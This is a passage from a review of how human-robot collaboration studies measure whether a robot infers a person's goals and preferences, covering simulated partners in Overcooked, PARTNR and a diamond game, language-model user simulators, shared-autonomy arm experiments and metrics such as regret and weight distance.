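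Even so, the result is a good reason to be careful with task share as a measure of understanding. Task share goes up both when the robot takes over work the person would otherwise have done and when it does the wrong thing next. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the number of tasks alone, so a study that reports task share also needs to report how long the team took.

The experiment has limits that matter for its main result. Because the researchers had drawn the figure's path in advance, participants could not slow down, turn back or steer in an obvious way to make the robot understand. Real people made the choices, but the Bayesian robot inferred them from movements that a program still produced. Liu and colleagues say the next step is to let participants control the figure directly.

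The clock also stopped whenever a participant had to choose a task, so the measured time excluded time spent wondering what the robot was doing. A robot that often changes its plan might well make participants spend longer on this.

Finally, Liu and colleagues used a simulated human to select the layouts. The simulated human preferred nearby tasks, a preference fitted to choices from a pilot experiment. They ran it on 104 generated layouts and kept the 15 where they expected the Bayesian and reactive robots to differ most, nine favouring one robot and six the other. This is a sensible way to detect a difference in a short experiment, but the average gain of 0.47 seconds applies to these 15 layouts. On other layouts, the gain could be larger, smaller or zero.

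### Overcooked and the copied human

A simulated person can also be built to imitate real people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn 20 points. Both players always want the same thing, so neither has to work out a hidden goal, such as whether the other wants a cup or a phone. Each player still has to predict the other's next move, such as which pot they will fill or which way they will walk around the counter.

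At the time, some of the best-known game-playing programs had learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works in competitive games because an opponent's mistake helps the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, a program picks a branch that would be worth 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

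To build simulated humans, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained an imitation program on each half. One imitation served as a training partner for their "human-aware" agent, and they held back the other as a "proxy human" for the test. Because the robot's model of people and the simulated person came from different games, the test was less circular. However, both imitations used the same method and came from the same pool of players, after the researchers had removed very poor games. Both also tended to get stuck, for instance by walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made them take a random step. Carroll and colleagues say that the training partner was in all likelihood closer to the proxy than to a real human.

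When paired with the proxy, the self-play agents did far worse than with copies of themselves, and much worse than the agent trained with a human model. As a reference, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy itself. This resembles an oracle condition, except that the agent receives the true model of its partner instead of the true goal.

Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error, and their results were less stable. A planner that had the exact program of the proxy performed well. When it planned with the other imitation, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse, even though the two imitations differed only in which half of the games they had learned from. If the researchers had tested the planner only with the model it already contained, they would have reported a success.

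Sixty people then took the proxy's place, each playing all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The agents ranked in the same order as in the simulation, but the differences between them were smaller.

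Carroll and colleagues think the gap shrank because people, unlike the proxy, adapt to their partner. In the most cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents kept carrying soup out by one route, even when a person was standing in it. People eventually noticed this and kept out of the way, which the proxy could not learn to do. A team's score depends on what both partners contribute, so a robot that understands nothing about people can still score reasonably well if the people learn to understand the robot.

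### What later work made of the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their result, which they considered unlikely. An imitation of a human plays erratically, so an agent that trains with one meets a wider range of situations, and this variety might help even if the imitation doesn't resemble people.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found evidence that the variety of situations agents train on matters a great deal when they play with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, in which each agent plays with a copy of itself, and then paired them with one another. In the largest kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies but only 59 with the other agents. Gessler and colleagues then saved situations from games between unfamiliar partners and used them as starting points for further training.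 Each agent still trained only with itself, so it learned nothing about its future partners, but the average score with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. In another kitchen, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to 8.

The paper concludes that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations and that the game is unsuitable for testing whether an agent can coordinate with a new partner. This goes somewhat further than the results support, since in one kitchen the gap only narrowed from 118 points to 71. The partners were also all programs, so the experiment doesn't show that varied starting points would have been enough with people. But a high score in the original game is weak evidence that an agent has understood its partner, because both players can see the whole kitchen and most layouts have only a few good ways to play.

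In the new version of the game, the recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one player can see it. The other has to infer it, for instance from the ingredients the first player puts in the pot. In the simpler of the two kitchens built around that clue, self-play agents averaged 172 points with their own partner and 36 with strangers. The additional starting points raised the average with strangers to 112. In kitchens where the players had to invent a signalling system as they went along, self-play agents averaged less than zero with strangers, and none of the methods tested came close to closing the gap.

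*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) criticises the assumption that both players want the same soup. It describes a person who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied set of skilled partners added onions to the pot anyway, producing mixed soups that nobody had ordered and that earned nothing. All its training partners had tried to maximise the score, so it had never played with anyone who had other preferences.

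The 2019 models that imitate human players have remained in use, and *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluated a new training method with them in three of the original kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead tested its agents with 25 real users, reasoning that people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. In *DuoCook* (2026), one of the newest kitchen benchmarks, a single model controls both cooks. The five models tested completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders. These scores give some indication of how well the models plan from images, but they don't test whether a model understands a partner, because there is no independent partner. *DuoCook* also acknowledges that its metrics do not directly measure the quality of coordination.

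### The naive robot wins

In Overcooked, the simulation at least put the agents in the right order. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, had a less reassuring experience. A person and a virtual robot collect diamonds on a screen without colliding. Pandya and colleagues compared three robots:

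- a naive robot that goes for whichever diamond is closest to it and makes no inference about the person
- a reactive robot that infers which diamond the person wants and takes the closest of the others
- a proactive robot that also estimates how its own choice would change the person's. If the person seems undecided, it tries to lead them to a choice that suits the team, and otherwise it tries not to disturb their plan.

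The robots first played with two simulated people. The stubborn one picks the closest diamond and sticks with it. The uncertain one works out which diamond the robot is after and picks another. This test was partly circular, because the robot inferred the simulated person's goal using the same formula that controlled that person's movement, so only the goal was unknown. Afterwards, 21 real people played, steering a figure on the screen with their hand in front of a camera. The table gives the average number of diamonds the team collected.

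| Robot | Stubborn simulated person | Uncertain simulated person | Both simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 18.9 |
| Reactive | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| Proactive | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 17.1 |

The simulated games were shorter than the real ones, so only the order of the robots is comparable. The naive robot came last when results were averaged over both simulated people, but first with real people, where all the differences were statistically significant. The order with real people was the same as with the uncertain simulated person. The overall simulation result depended on using the two types of simulated person about equally often. On these averages, the naive robot would have ranked above the proactive one if more than about 81% of the simulated people had been uncertain. Nobody could have known the right proportion before the study with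 real people.

Pandya and colleagues attribute the result to the naive robot's predictability. It commits to a diamond at once, so people can see where it is going and take another. The robots that try to infer the person's goal have to wait for evidence, and meanwhile the person may be waiting for them. In this game, teams did best with a robot that had no understanding of its partner, because the person could understand the robot and adapt to it. But only 19% of people ranked the naive robot as their favorite, compared with 47% for the proactive robot.

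Pandya and colleagues wanted to know how often the robot made people abandon their original goal. In the simulation, they could measure this directly. The uncertain simulated person changed goals in 61% of games with the naive robot, 42% with the reactive one and 18% with the proactive one. They couldn't see when real people changed their intentions, so they measured *hesitation time*, the time a person waits before reaching for a diamond, and treated it as a sign of how much mental effort the choice took.

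People hesitated for an average of 0.95 seconds with the naive robot, 1.2 seconds with the reactive robot and 0.87 seconds with the proactive one. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that they often changed their initial choice because of the robot. The naive robot scored 3.7, the proactive one 2.7 and the reactive one 1.7, so people reported changing their minds least with the robot that made them hesitate longest. Someone who sees a robot rush towards their diamond can switch quickly and without much thought, while someone facing a robot that waits for them may stick to their choice but take longer to act on it. Hesitation may well be a fair measure of effort, but it did not work as a proxy for changes of intention in this study.

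The questionnaire results also partly differ from the simulation's. In both, the naive robot changed people's goals most often, but the order of the other two robots is reversed. The questionnaire relies on memory, which is also unreliable, so it isn't certain which source is wrong.

### Language models as the simulated human

More recently, researchers have used language models as simulated people. These models can follow instructions and choose from many kinds of action without anyone writing a formula for human behaviour. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated houses, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. One language model controls the robot and another the human figure. The instruction states the overall goal, so the robot only has to work out which part of the job its partner is doing.

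Chang and colleagues then let 129 people control the human figure with a keyboard and mouse. They also had people do the tasks alone, and in pairs where one person controlled the robot.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Steps needed | Sub-tasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model alone | 73% | 2,519 | – |
| Simulated human and robot | 73% | 3,295 | about 60% |
| One person alone | 93% | 3,047 | – |
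| Person and robot, large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and robot, small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |
| Two people, one as the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |

The simulation correctly predicted that the robot would slow people down. The robot slowed the simulated human by about 31%, and real people by 40% with the large model and 13% with the small one. Two people together were faster than one, so the tasks do allow useful teamwork.

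The simulation was badly wrong about how the work would be divided. With a simulated partner, the robot did about 60% of the sub-tasks, almost exactly the share in a team of two people. With a real partner, it did between 16% and 26%. Anyone who had looked only at task share in the simulation would have concluded that the robot contributed as much as a human partner.

The simulation also failed to show which robot people would work with better. With a simulated partner, the large and small models needed almost the same number of steps, and the large one completed slightly more tasks. With real people, the small model needed 19% fewer steps than the large one. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the small model making decisions 8.6 times faster. People presumably keep working while a slow robot is still deciding.

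The share of tasks completed rose from 73% to about 91% when real people replaced the simulated human, because people noticed the robot's mistakes and worked around them, which the simulated human did not do. Chang and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast, in which people solve 93% of tasks and the language models only 30%. But the 30% comes from a version in which the models also had unreliable object recognition and imperfect motor skills. The 73% comes from a version with neither problem, so it is the fairer figure to compare with the results with people.

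In a rough equivalent of an oracle condition, one model controlled both figures and so always had access to the partner's next action. The pair then needed 2,298 steps instead of 3,295. Part of that reduction comes from having access to the partner's intention and part from being able to decide it, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### How human are the simulated humans?

Chang and colleagues compared the results of teams. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and compares simulated people with real ones, in customer service by text. An AI agent handled 165 airline and shopping requests, first for 451 people who played the customer from written instructions, then for 31 language models given the same instructions. The people and the models were therefore assigned the same goals, and only their behaviour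 could differ.

Language models playing the user behaved quite differently from real people. About 29% of people's turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49%. The models tended to supply all the details at the start and seldom complained when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of requests from real people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

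This is the opposite of what happened in the simulated houses, where the language model was a harder partner than a real person because it could not make up for the robot's mistakes. Researchers therefore can't correct for a simulated user by subtracting a standard amount from the score. The error can even change direction within one benchmark. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

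More capable language models are not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to real users. The best reached 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When they told one model about the differences they had found and asked it to behave accordingly, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

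The study also raises doubts about automatic scoring. The benchmark counts a request as completed if the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. Real users thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the cases this check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the cases it marked as successes. Some disagreement is expected, because customers can't see every rule the agent has to follow. But a robotics benchmark that checks only where objects end up could have the same problem.

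Text conversations leave out much of what makes a robot's partner hard to simulate, such as reaching across the table or standing in front of the fridge. Zhou and colleagues say that each setting needs its own comparison with people. They suggest running the full comparison with simulated users, which remain the only affordable way to compare dozens of systems, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. It would stay the same for the main comparison in Overcooked, but not for the diamond game.

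## Laboratory experiments with physical robots

When a physical robot misunderstands someone, the person finds out at once, for example because its arm moves towards the wrong cup and they have to pull it back. Laboratory experiments let researchers study these misunderstandings while controlling the task, and most follow a similar plan.

In a typical experiment, 10 to 25 people, many of them from the university campus, use a robot arm at a table for about an hour. They do small household or assembly tasks, such as putting bottles on a shelf. Each person tries the new method and two or three others for comparison, often including plain joystick control, in which the robot doesn't infer what the person wants. This within-subjects design is useful with such small groups because a few people who handle a joystick badly affect every method's results equally.

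When each participant tries every method, people improve with practice, so the method they try last has an advantage. Researchers therefore vary the order, either at random or with a Latin square, in which every method takes every position equally often. With four methods and 12 participants, each method comes first for three people. The computer logs times and joystick movements during the task, and participants fill in a questionnaire after each method.

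### Blending the person's commands with the robot's

Many of these experiments use shared autonomy, usually with a joystick. The standard way to combine the person's commands with the program's is *blending*:

a = α × robot action + (1 − α) × human action

Here, a is the arm's movement, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the robot's share of control. Suppose the robot's hand is halfway between a cup on the left and a phone on the right. The person steers left at 5 cm per second, but the robot wrongly infers that she wants the phone and commands 5 cm per second to the right. With α at 0.1, the hand moves left at 4 cm per second, and she may hardly notice the mistake. At 0.5, the hand doesn't move. At 0.8, it moves right at 3 cm per second while she holds the joystick to the left.

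Designers often raise α as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. The person then steers much less when the robot is right, but the robot's mistakes are hardest to correct when it is most confident.

Dragan and Srinivasa described this kind of blending in 2013. In a 2018 journal article, Javdani and colleagues described a program that lets the robot help before it is confident of the person's goal. The program helps towards all the likely goals at once, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If a canteen and a block both lie to the left, the arm can move left before it is clear which of them the person wants. However, the designers still have to give the program a list of possible goals.

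### Time and effort as signs of correct inference

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built a system called VOSA that finds objects with a camera on the robot's hand and treats each one as a possible goal. Their 18 participants used VOSA, plain teleoperation and a system called SAG, without being told which was which. SAG infers goals and blends its commands with the person's exactly as VOSA does, but the researchers give it the objects' positions. The paper calls SAG an oracle, though it is given only the possible goals and not which of them the person wants.

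Belsare and colleagues measured how long each task took and how much people pushed the joystick, and treated low values as signs that the robot had inferred the goal correctly. They did not report how often the robot's best guess was right.

In the simplest task, participants moved two objects onto pedestals, and SAG had accurate positions for everything. VOSA was significantly faster than plain teleoperation, needed much less joystick input, and finished within about 8 seconds (10.5%) of SAG. In the second task, a person kept unloading drinks onto the table while the participant put them on a shelf, so SAG's positions became outdated. Even then, VOSA took only 1.7% less time than SAG, which was not a significant difference.

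In the third task, the researchers left the target off SAG's list of possible goals. The target stood behind and between two objects that were on the list, and as the participant steered towards it, the robot kept pulling the hand towards one or other of them. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" SAG did significantly worse than plain teleoperation, and nobody chose it as their favourite. Because SAG and VOSA differed only in their lists of possible goals, this is good evidence that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

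The formula for the robot's confidence made the problem worse. It gives a weight of 0.3 to how well the joystick direction matches the direction of an object, and 0.7 to how close the hand is to that object. If the hand is right beside the wrong object, the robot's confidence in that object is 1.0 when the person pushes towards it at full strength and still 0.4 when she pushes directly away. The formula also counts closeness as evidence when the robot's own assistance brought the hand there, the error Javdani and colleagues had warned about.

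The questionnaire asked participants how confident they were that the robot "recognized the objective", and their answers did not match how quickly they completed the tasks. In the pedestal task, VOSA was faster than plain teleoperation, but the ratings did not differ significantly on any question. In the shelving task, VOSA and SAG took almost the same time, but VOSA scored significantly higher for recognising the objective (5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for SAG). Plain teleoperation, which recognises nothing, scored about 2 in both the shelving task and the trap, so about 2 is the baseline on this question for a robot with no understanding.

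Joystick effort also depends on how willing people are to let the robot take over. Three participants preferred plain teleoperation in every task and pushed the joystick more than average throughout, even though their training had encouraged them to trust the robot when it seemed to be right. The same correct inference will save these people less effort than it saves people who release the joystick.

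### Scoring the robot's guess directly

In VOSA, a goal is an object or a place to put it, but someone holding a sponge might want to clean a plate, wipe the table or put the sponge away. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest such goals and revise them as the scene changes. For example, "put food in the oven" becomes a candidate once the person has opened the oven.

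The program generates many suggested goals and groups those that mean the same thing. It estimates the chance that another suggestion would be new from the share of suggestions that have come up only once, and stops when that chance falls to 5%. For example, if two goals have come up once each among 40 suggestions, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%. The program then drops the goals that came up only once and gives each remaining goal a starting probability in proportion to how often it came up.

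The robot then updates its belief about the person's goal using Bayes' rule and a version of the noisy-rationality model. In this version, an action's value for a goal is how closely the joystick direction matches how the robot would move to achieve that goal. Fu and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a particle filter, a standard technique that represents a belief as a changing set of weighted guesses.

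They also cap the robot's belief in any one goal at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, so that it can't become overconfident. In the cup-and-phone example with β at 2, a person who changed her mind after ten movements towards the cup needed ten towards the phone to undo them. With this cap, she would need three.

The 12 participants steered an arm through household tasks in three scenes with this method and three others:

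- plain teleoperation
- CASPER (2025), which uses a language model that also takes in images to infer the goal from the steering so far, and takes over the whole action once the person's intent is confirmed
- SAPS (2026), which blends the joystick commands with those of a large pretrained robot-control model. Users told it their goal aloud, for instance "open the cabinet".

Fu and colleagues recorded how often their own method and CASPER inferred the right goal, which measures understanding without relying on speed. CASPER was right less often, and people had to override its wrong guesses until it found the right goal, which increased its total time. One complaint was that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

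The new method and plain teleoperation were similar in success and completion time, but people spent less of that time working the joystick with the new method. They evidently cared about this, since 11 of the 12 chose the new method as their favourite and the other chose plain teleoperation.

SAPS was the only robot that people told what they wanted, but 8 of the 12 participants ranked it last, and some said it "often resisted their inputs". A robot can have the right goal and still help badly, for instance by approaching a cabinet handle from an angle the person doesn't want. If researchers had judged SAPS's inference by how well the task went, they would have blamed the poor result on a wrong inference, even though SAPS had been given the goal.

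The ranking is weaker evidence about inference, though, because the robots also differed in how forcefully they intervened. The new method keeps α, the robot's share of control, at 0 until its belief in a goal exceeds 0.8, then raises it only to 0.1. CASPER takes over completely, and SAPS calculates the robot's share by its own rule. People may have preferred the new method largely because it was easy to overrule. Testing a version of CASPER with equally gentle assistance would have shown how much of the difference came from CASPER's wrong guesses.

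The goals in this study were also open-ended only for the robot. The researchers had chosen the tasks, which is why they could score the guesses. But researchers tend to choose sensible tasks, which are also the kind of goals a language model tends to suggest. Someone who wants to microwave a sponge to disinfect it has a good reason, but the program may well drop that goal because it came up only once. A study in which people chose their own goals would probably produce more such cases.

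### Changes of intention at the assembly table

Most of these experiments assign one goal per trial. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, however, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) let 10 participants choose the order of their work and made the robot fail occasionally so that participants had to change their plans.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a participant and a robot assembled four pairs of wire connectors. The participant placed one half of a connector on the other, and the robot pushed them together. The robot had to infer which connector the participant was working on from the position of the participant's wrist. Huang and colleagues added a small random error to where the robot pushed, so some connectors did not close. The robot couldn't detect these failures, so the participant had to notice them, take hold of the arm and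 guide it back.

The robot had to track two intentions: which connector the person was working on, and whether they wanted to work separately or guide the arm. It also checked for signs that it had mistaken a hand passing nearby for a request to guide the arm, and withdrew if it found them.

The method allows for changes of mind by assuming a 1% chance that the intention has changed since the last update. It updates 30 times a second, so the assumed chance of at least one change within a second is about 26%. In the cup-and-phone example, if the chance of a change were 1% at each movement, ten movements towards the cup would make the odds about 170 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Four movements towards the phone would then reverse the robot's guess.

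Provoking changes of plan through failure is more realistic than telling people when to change their minds, because participants had a reason to change and nobody had fixed the moment in advance. But it makes the true intention harder to establish. Huang and colleagues counted by hand the failed connectors and the false detections of a request for guidance. They report step-by-step accuracy for only one illustrative trial, where it was 90% for the connector and 88% for the choice between working separately and guiding the arm. For simplicity, they labelled every movement between two locations in that trial as a return to the parts tray, although the person may have intended something else.

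The model also assumes that people choose their goals independently of what the robot does, but in this experiment the robot's failures were a main reason people changed their goals.

Everyone used four versions of the robot, six times each. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot | Time per trial | Energy the person used | Rated efficiency | Rated grasp of which part the person meant |
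|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works separately, no guidance possible | 103 s | – | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Moves only when guided by hand | 64 s | 31.8 J | 2.0 | – |
| Tracks intentions | 171 s | 13.4 J | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Tracks intentions and corrects itself | 167 s | 8.9 J | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The robot that moved only when guided by hand inferred nothing, yet it left no connector unassembled and finished in less than 40% of the time the self-correcting robot needed. Completion time would therefore have been a very poor measure of understanding in this experiment. The first robot's time of 103 seconds is not really comparable, because it left an average of 1.84 connectors unassembled.

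Participants nevertheless rated the two slowest robots as the most efficient. They may have been thinking of their own effort, since guiding the arm by hand took more than three times as much of their energy as working with the self-correcting robot. Practice may also have affected the ratings. Huang and colleagues describe varying the order of only the two tracking robots, and one participant's comment suggests that the simpler robots came first.

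The two tracking robots differ only in self-correction, so comparing them best isolates its effect. Participants rated the self-correcting robot 4.7 and the other 3.7 for recognising whether they wanted to guide it, a significant difference. In trials with at least one false detection, the self-correcting robot was also about 24 seconds faster on average, but the standard errors of the two averages were 29 and 39 seconds, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

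### Changing goals and unlisted goals in the kitchen

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, study a harder kind of change, where a person switches recipes without saying so. Some of the work already done may still be useful. For example, a cook who has fetched yogurt and berries for a smoothie and then decides to make a parfait can still use both ingredients but no longer needs the blender.

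The robot keeps several versions of the cook's action history, each leaving out different earlier actions. As long as at least one version fits a known way of making some recipe, the robot assumes the goal hasn't changed. When none fits, it infers that the cook has switched goals and looks for a new goal that explains as many of the earlier actions as possible. It discards the most specific actions first, because a general one such as fetching a bowl is likely to remain useful.

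A high average accuracy can hide such a robot's slow response to the switch, so Ghose and colleagues also count the steps between the switch and the first correct guess. They record the robot's last wrong guess too, since the first correct one may be luck. They simulated the 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another, and in one version the simulated cook made a mistake in 10% of steps. Their method recovered faster after a switch than an existing Bayesian method that relies mainly on recent actions.

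The test with a physical robot was much smaller. One of the researchers played the cook, starting a berry smoothie and then switching to a fruit parfait by adding yogurt to a glass. The new method soon detected the switch, while the Bayesian method had difficulty until the final step. The researcher began with the same actions and made the same switch at the same moment for both methods, which made the comparison fair but also close to a replay test. A cook who didn't know the program might have reacted to the robot's mistakes or changed their mind less clearly.

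In Ghose and colleagues' work on open-ended goals from actions and language, the robot can ask questions, but it does so only when its uncertainty about the goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot asked about two questions per session. With the larger of two language models, its best guess was correct in 79% of steps when it could ask questions and 57.5% when it could not. But Ghose and colleagues also report that the last wrong guess came within the first 6 to 7% of the session. The robot would then have been right for at least 93% of the session, which contradicts the 79% figure if both describe the same guesses.

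Three people from the research group who had not worked on the project then cooked with a physical robot. They had more freedom than they would have had with an assigned goal, because they named their recipe only at the end, when they also marked which of the robot's actions did not belong to it. One participant asked for "something healthy" and began gathering vegetables, and the robot asked whether the dish would go in a pan or a bowl. The answer suggested a salad, but the participant later marked one of the robot's steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake.

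The goal a person reports after an experiment may differ from the one they started with, because the robot's actions can change what they want. Researchers could ask people to write down their goal before they start and again at the end, then report any difference as a separate finding.

### Robots that act to reveal the goal

A robot can also influence people's movements so that they reveal more about their goals. Ghose and colleagues use the term *critical decision point* for a situation in which people with different goals would take different next actions. In one example, a cook and a robot have gathered vegetables that suit both a salad and a stew. The robot fetches the last shared ingredient instead of starting to fill the pan. The cook then has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, and the robot can infer the meal from that choice.

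The robot finds such situations by planning a few steps ahead and comparing what people with different goals would do next. In cooking, it creates them by doing the general jobs itself and leaving the specific ones to the person. Ghose and colleagues also tested the idea in a hide-and-seek game, where the person doesn't want to help. A robot that steered the person towards critical decision points caught them sooner than one that searched at random or chased them whenever they were visible.

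Recordings can't test a method like this, because the robot's own actions determine what evidence it gets. In the cooking study, the cook and robot strictly take turns, so the cook has to do something revealing once the general jobs are gone. In an ordinary kitchen, the cook could wait. The method also assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect what people want. If the robot fetches a soup bowl to see what happens next, some people will decide they want soup, and the robot would then be right about a goal it had helped to create.

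### Showing people what the robot believes

Telling people the robot's current estimate of their goal is a simpler way to get useful evidence from them. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, added four kinds of feedback to VOSA. A screen or a voice gave either the robot's best guess alone or several candidate goals with the robot's confidence in each. The 25 participants also used plain teleoperation and VOSA without feedback. They placed groceries on a shelf, then sorted rubbish from a more cluttered table.

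Feedback improved the match between the robot's inferred goal and the participant's real one, and people had to correct the robot less. All the versions with assistance used the same program for inference and blending, so the improvement must have come from the people. Someone who sees a box drawn around the wrong bottle can steer clearly towards the right one before the arm has gone far.

Belsare and colleagues found that showing the robot's whole belief did not consistently improve trust or the match between the two goals. For the shelf, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the candidates and 24% preferred the one with only the best guess. For the cluttered table, 16% preferred all the candidates and 48% the best guess. A screen full of boxes and percentages is presumably hard to read while steering an arm. For the shelf, nobody preferred the version that read out several candidates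 and their probabilities, and for the table, 8% did.

Unlike in the 2025 study, participants knew which version they were using, which was hard to avoid because they could see or hear the feedback. Their stated preferences may therefore partly reflect what they expected to like.

### Does a faster task mean that the robot understood?

Researchers often find that people finish sooner or push the joystick less with a new method, and conclude that the robot understood them better. That conclusion is sometimes right, but the same result can also come from better assistance, from the person adapting to the robot, or from comparing the new method with a weak one.

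Better assistance can greatly reduce unnecessary steps even when the robot's best guess about what a person wants is hardly more accurate. In the simulations of open-ended goals by Ghose and colleagues, a small language model used alone named the right recipe in 56.4% of steps and caused 13.1 unnecessary steps per session. The new method without questions was right in 57.5% of steps but caused only 4.9 unnecessary ones. The right recipe was more often among its top three guesses, but part of the gain probably came from planning ahead and choosing actions that suited several likely recipes. Anyone who saw only the number of steps would have overestimated how much better the robot understood what the person wanted.

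People also adapt, learning when to let go of the joystick and which movements the robot interprets correctly. In the third scene used by Fu and colleagues, people repeated the tasks three times with the new method so that it could learn from their corrections. Its success rate reached 100%, compared with about 67% for SAPS, but by the third attempt the participants had practised too. Three attempts with plain teleoperation would have shown how much people improve without the robot's help.

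A comparison method can perform poorly because of the task, the controls or the way the researchers set it up. SAG failed in the 2025 study because Belsare and colleagues deliberately left out its target, as they state. Plain teleoperation was laborious in the same study because participants steered with one joystick and had to switch between horizontal and vertical movement. Many wheelchair-mounted arms work in a similar way, so the comparison is relevant to their users, but almost any reasonable assistance would look good against controls like these.

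An oracle condition, in which the robot is given the true goal, is the best way to separate inference from assistance, as long as the robot keeps the same skills and the same α. If the robot is hardly faster when given the goal than when it has to infer it, wrong guesses are causing little delay, and any remaining problems come from how the robot helps. SAPS is not a suitable oracle for the method of Fu and colleagues because it is given the goal and also helps in a different way.

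The opposite condition, in which the robot gives the same assistance towards an object chosen at random, would be just as informative. If people still finished as quickly as with a robot that inferred their goal, inference could not be the reason for the gain. None of these studies includes this condition, although SAG's failure with the hidden target gives some idea of what would happen.

Researchers should also log the robot's belief at every step and compare it with the assigned goal, as the 2026 studies by Fu and colleagues and Belsare and colleagues do in different ways. They can then check whether trials were faster when the robot guessed correctly early. But a clear view of the target might make a trial both easier to interpret and quicker to finish, so they need to compare trials with the same object in the same place.

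## Experiments on preferences and values

In a test of goal inference, the person eventually does something that helps show what the goal is, such as picking up the cup, but no single action does this for a preference. Someone who always wants the robot to carry her coffee slowly may be worried about the carpet or may dislike fast machines, and her behaviour is the same in both cases.

Suppose the woman at the table now wants the robot to clear it. She cares about how many minutes of work it saves her and how many things it puts back in their usual places. Researchers call such measurable properties *features*, and usually write the reward function as a weighted sum of them. If each minute saved is worth 0.8 to her and each thing put back is worth 0.2, her true weights are (0.8, 0.2). Option A saves 10 minutes and puts nothing back, so its features are (10, 0). Option B saves 5 minutes and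 puts 12 things back, so its features are (5, 12). A is worth 8.0 to her and B is worth 6.4, so she chooses A. But if the two weights add up to 1, anyone whose weight for minutes is above about 0.71 would also choose A.

More choices narrow the range, but some ambiguity remains however many she makes. Weights of (8, 2) favour the same options as (0.8, 0.2). In the noisy-rationality model, multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so researchers can't tell from her choices whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully. They often deal with this by making the weights add up to 1.

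Features that always change together cause a different problem. If every minute saved means leaving two more things out of place, a person who keeps picking the faster plan shows only that she cares more about saving a minute than about keeping two things in place. The robot can predict all these choices correctly and still be wrong about a plan that breaks that pattern.

### Three scores that can disagree

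*Weight distance* is the distance between the true and inferred weights, usually the straight-line distance. Suppose two robots have watched the woman, and a tidy robot has inferred (0.6, 0.4) and a speedy robot (1.0, 0.0). Both are 0.28 away from the true weights. The tidy robot scores A at 6.0 and B at 7.8, so it carries out B.

*Regret* is the value she loses as a result, measured with her true weights: 8.0 − 6.4 = 1.6. The speedy robot chooses A, so its regret is zero.

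*Held-out choice agreement* is the share of choices the robot predicts correctly among those it did not learn from. The table adds three choices to the original one.

| Option A | Option B | Her choice | Tidy robot | Speedy robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 0 things | 5 minutes, 12 things | A (8.0 against 6.4) | B, regret 1.6 | A |
| 6 minutes, 0 things | 5 minutes, 10 things | B (6.0 against 4.8) | B | A, regret 1.2 |
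| 4 minutes, 0 things | 3 minutes, 5 things | B (3.4 against 3.2) | B | A, regret 0.2 |
| 8 minutes, 2 things | 2 minutes, 4 things | A (6.8 against 2.4) | A | A |

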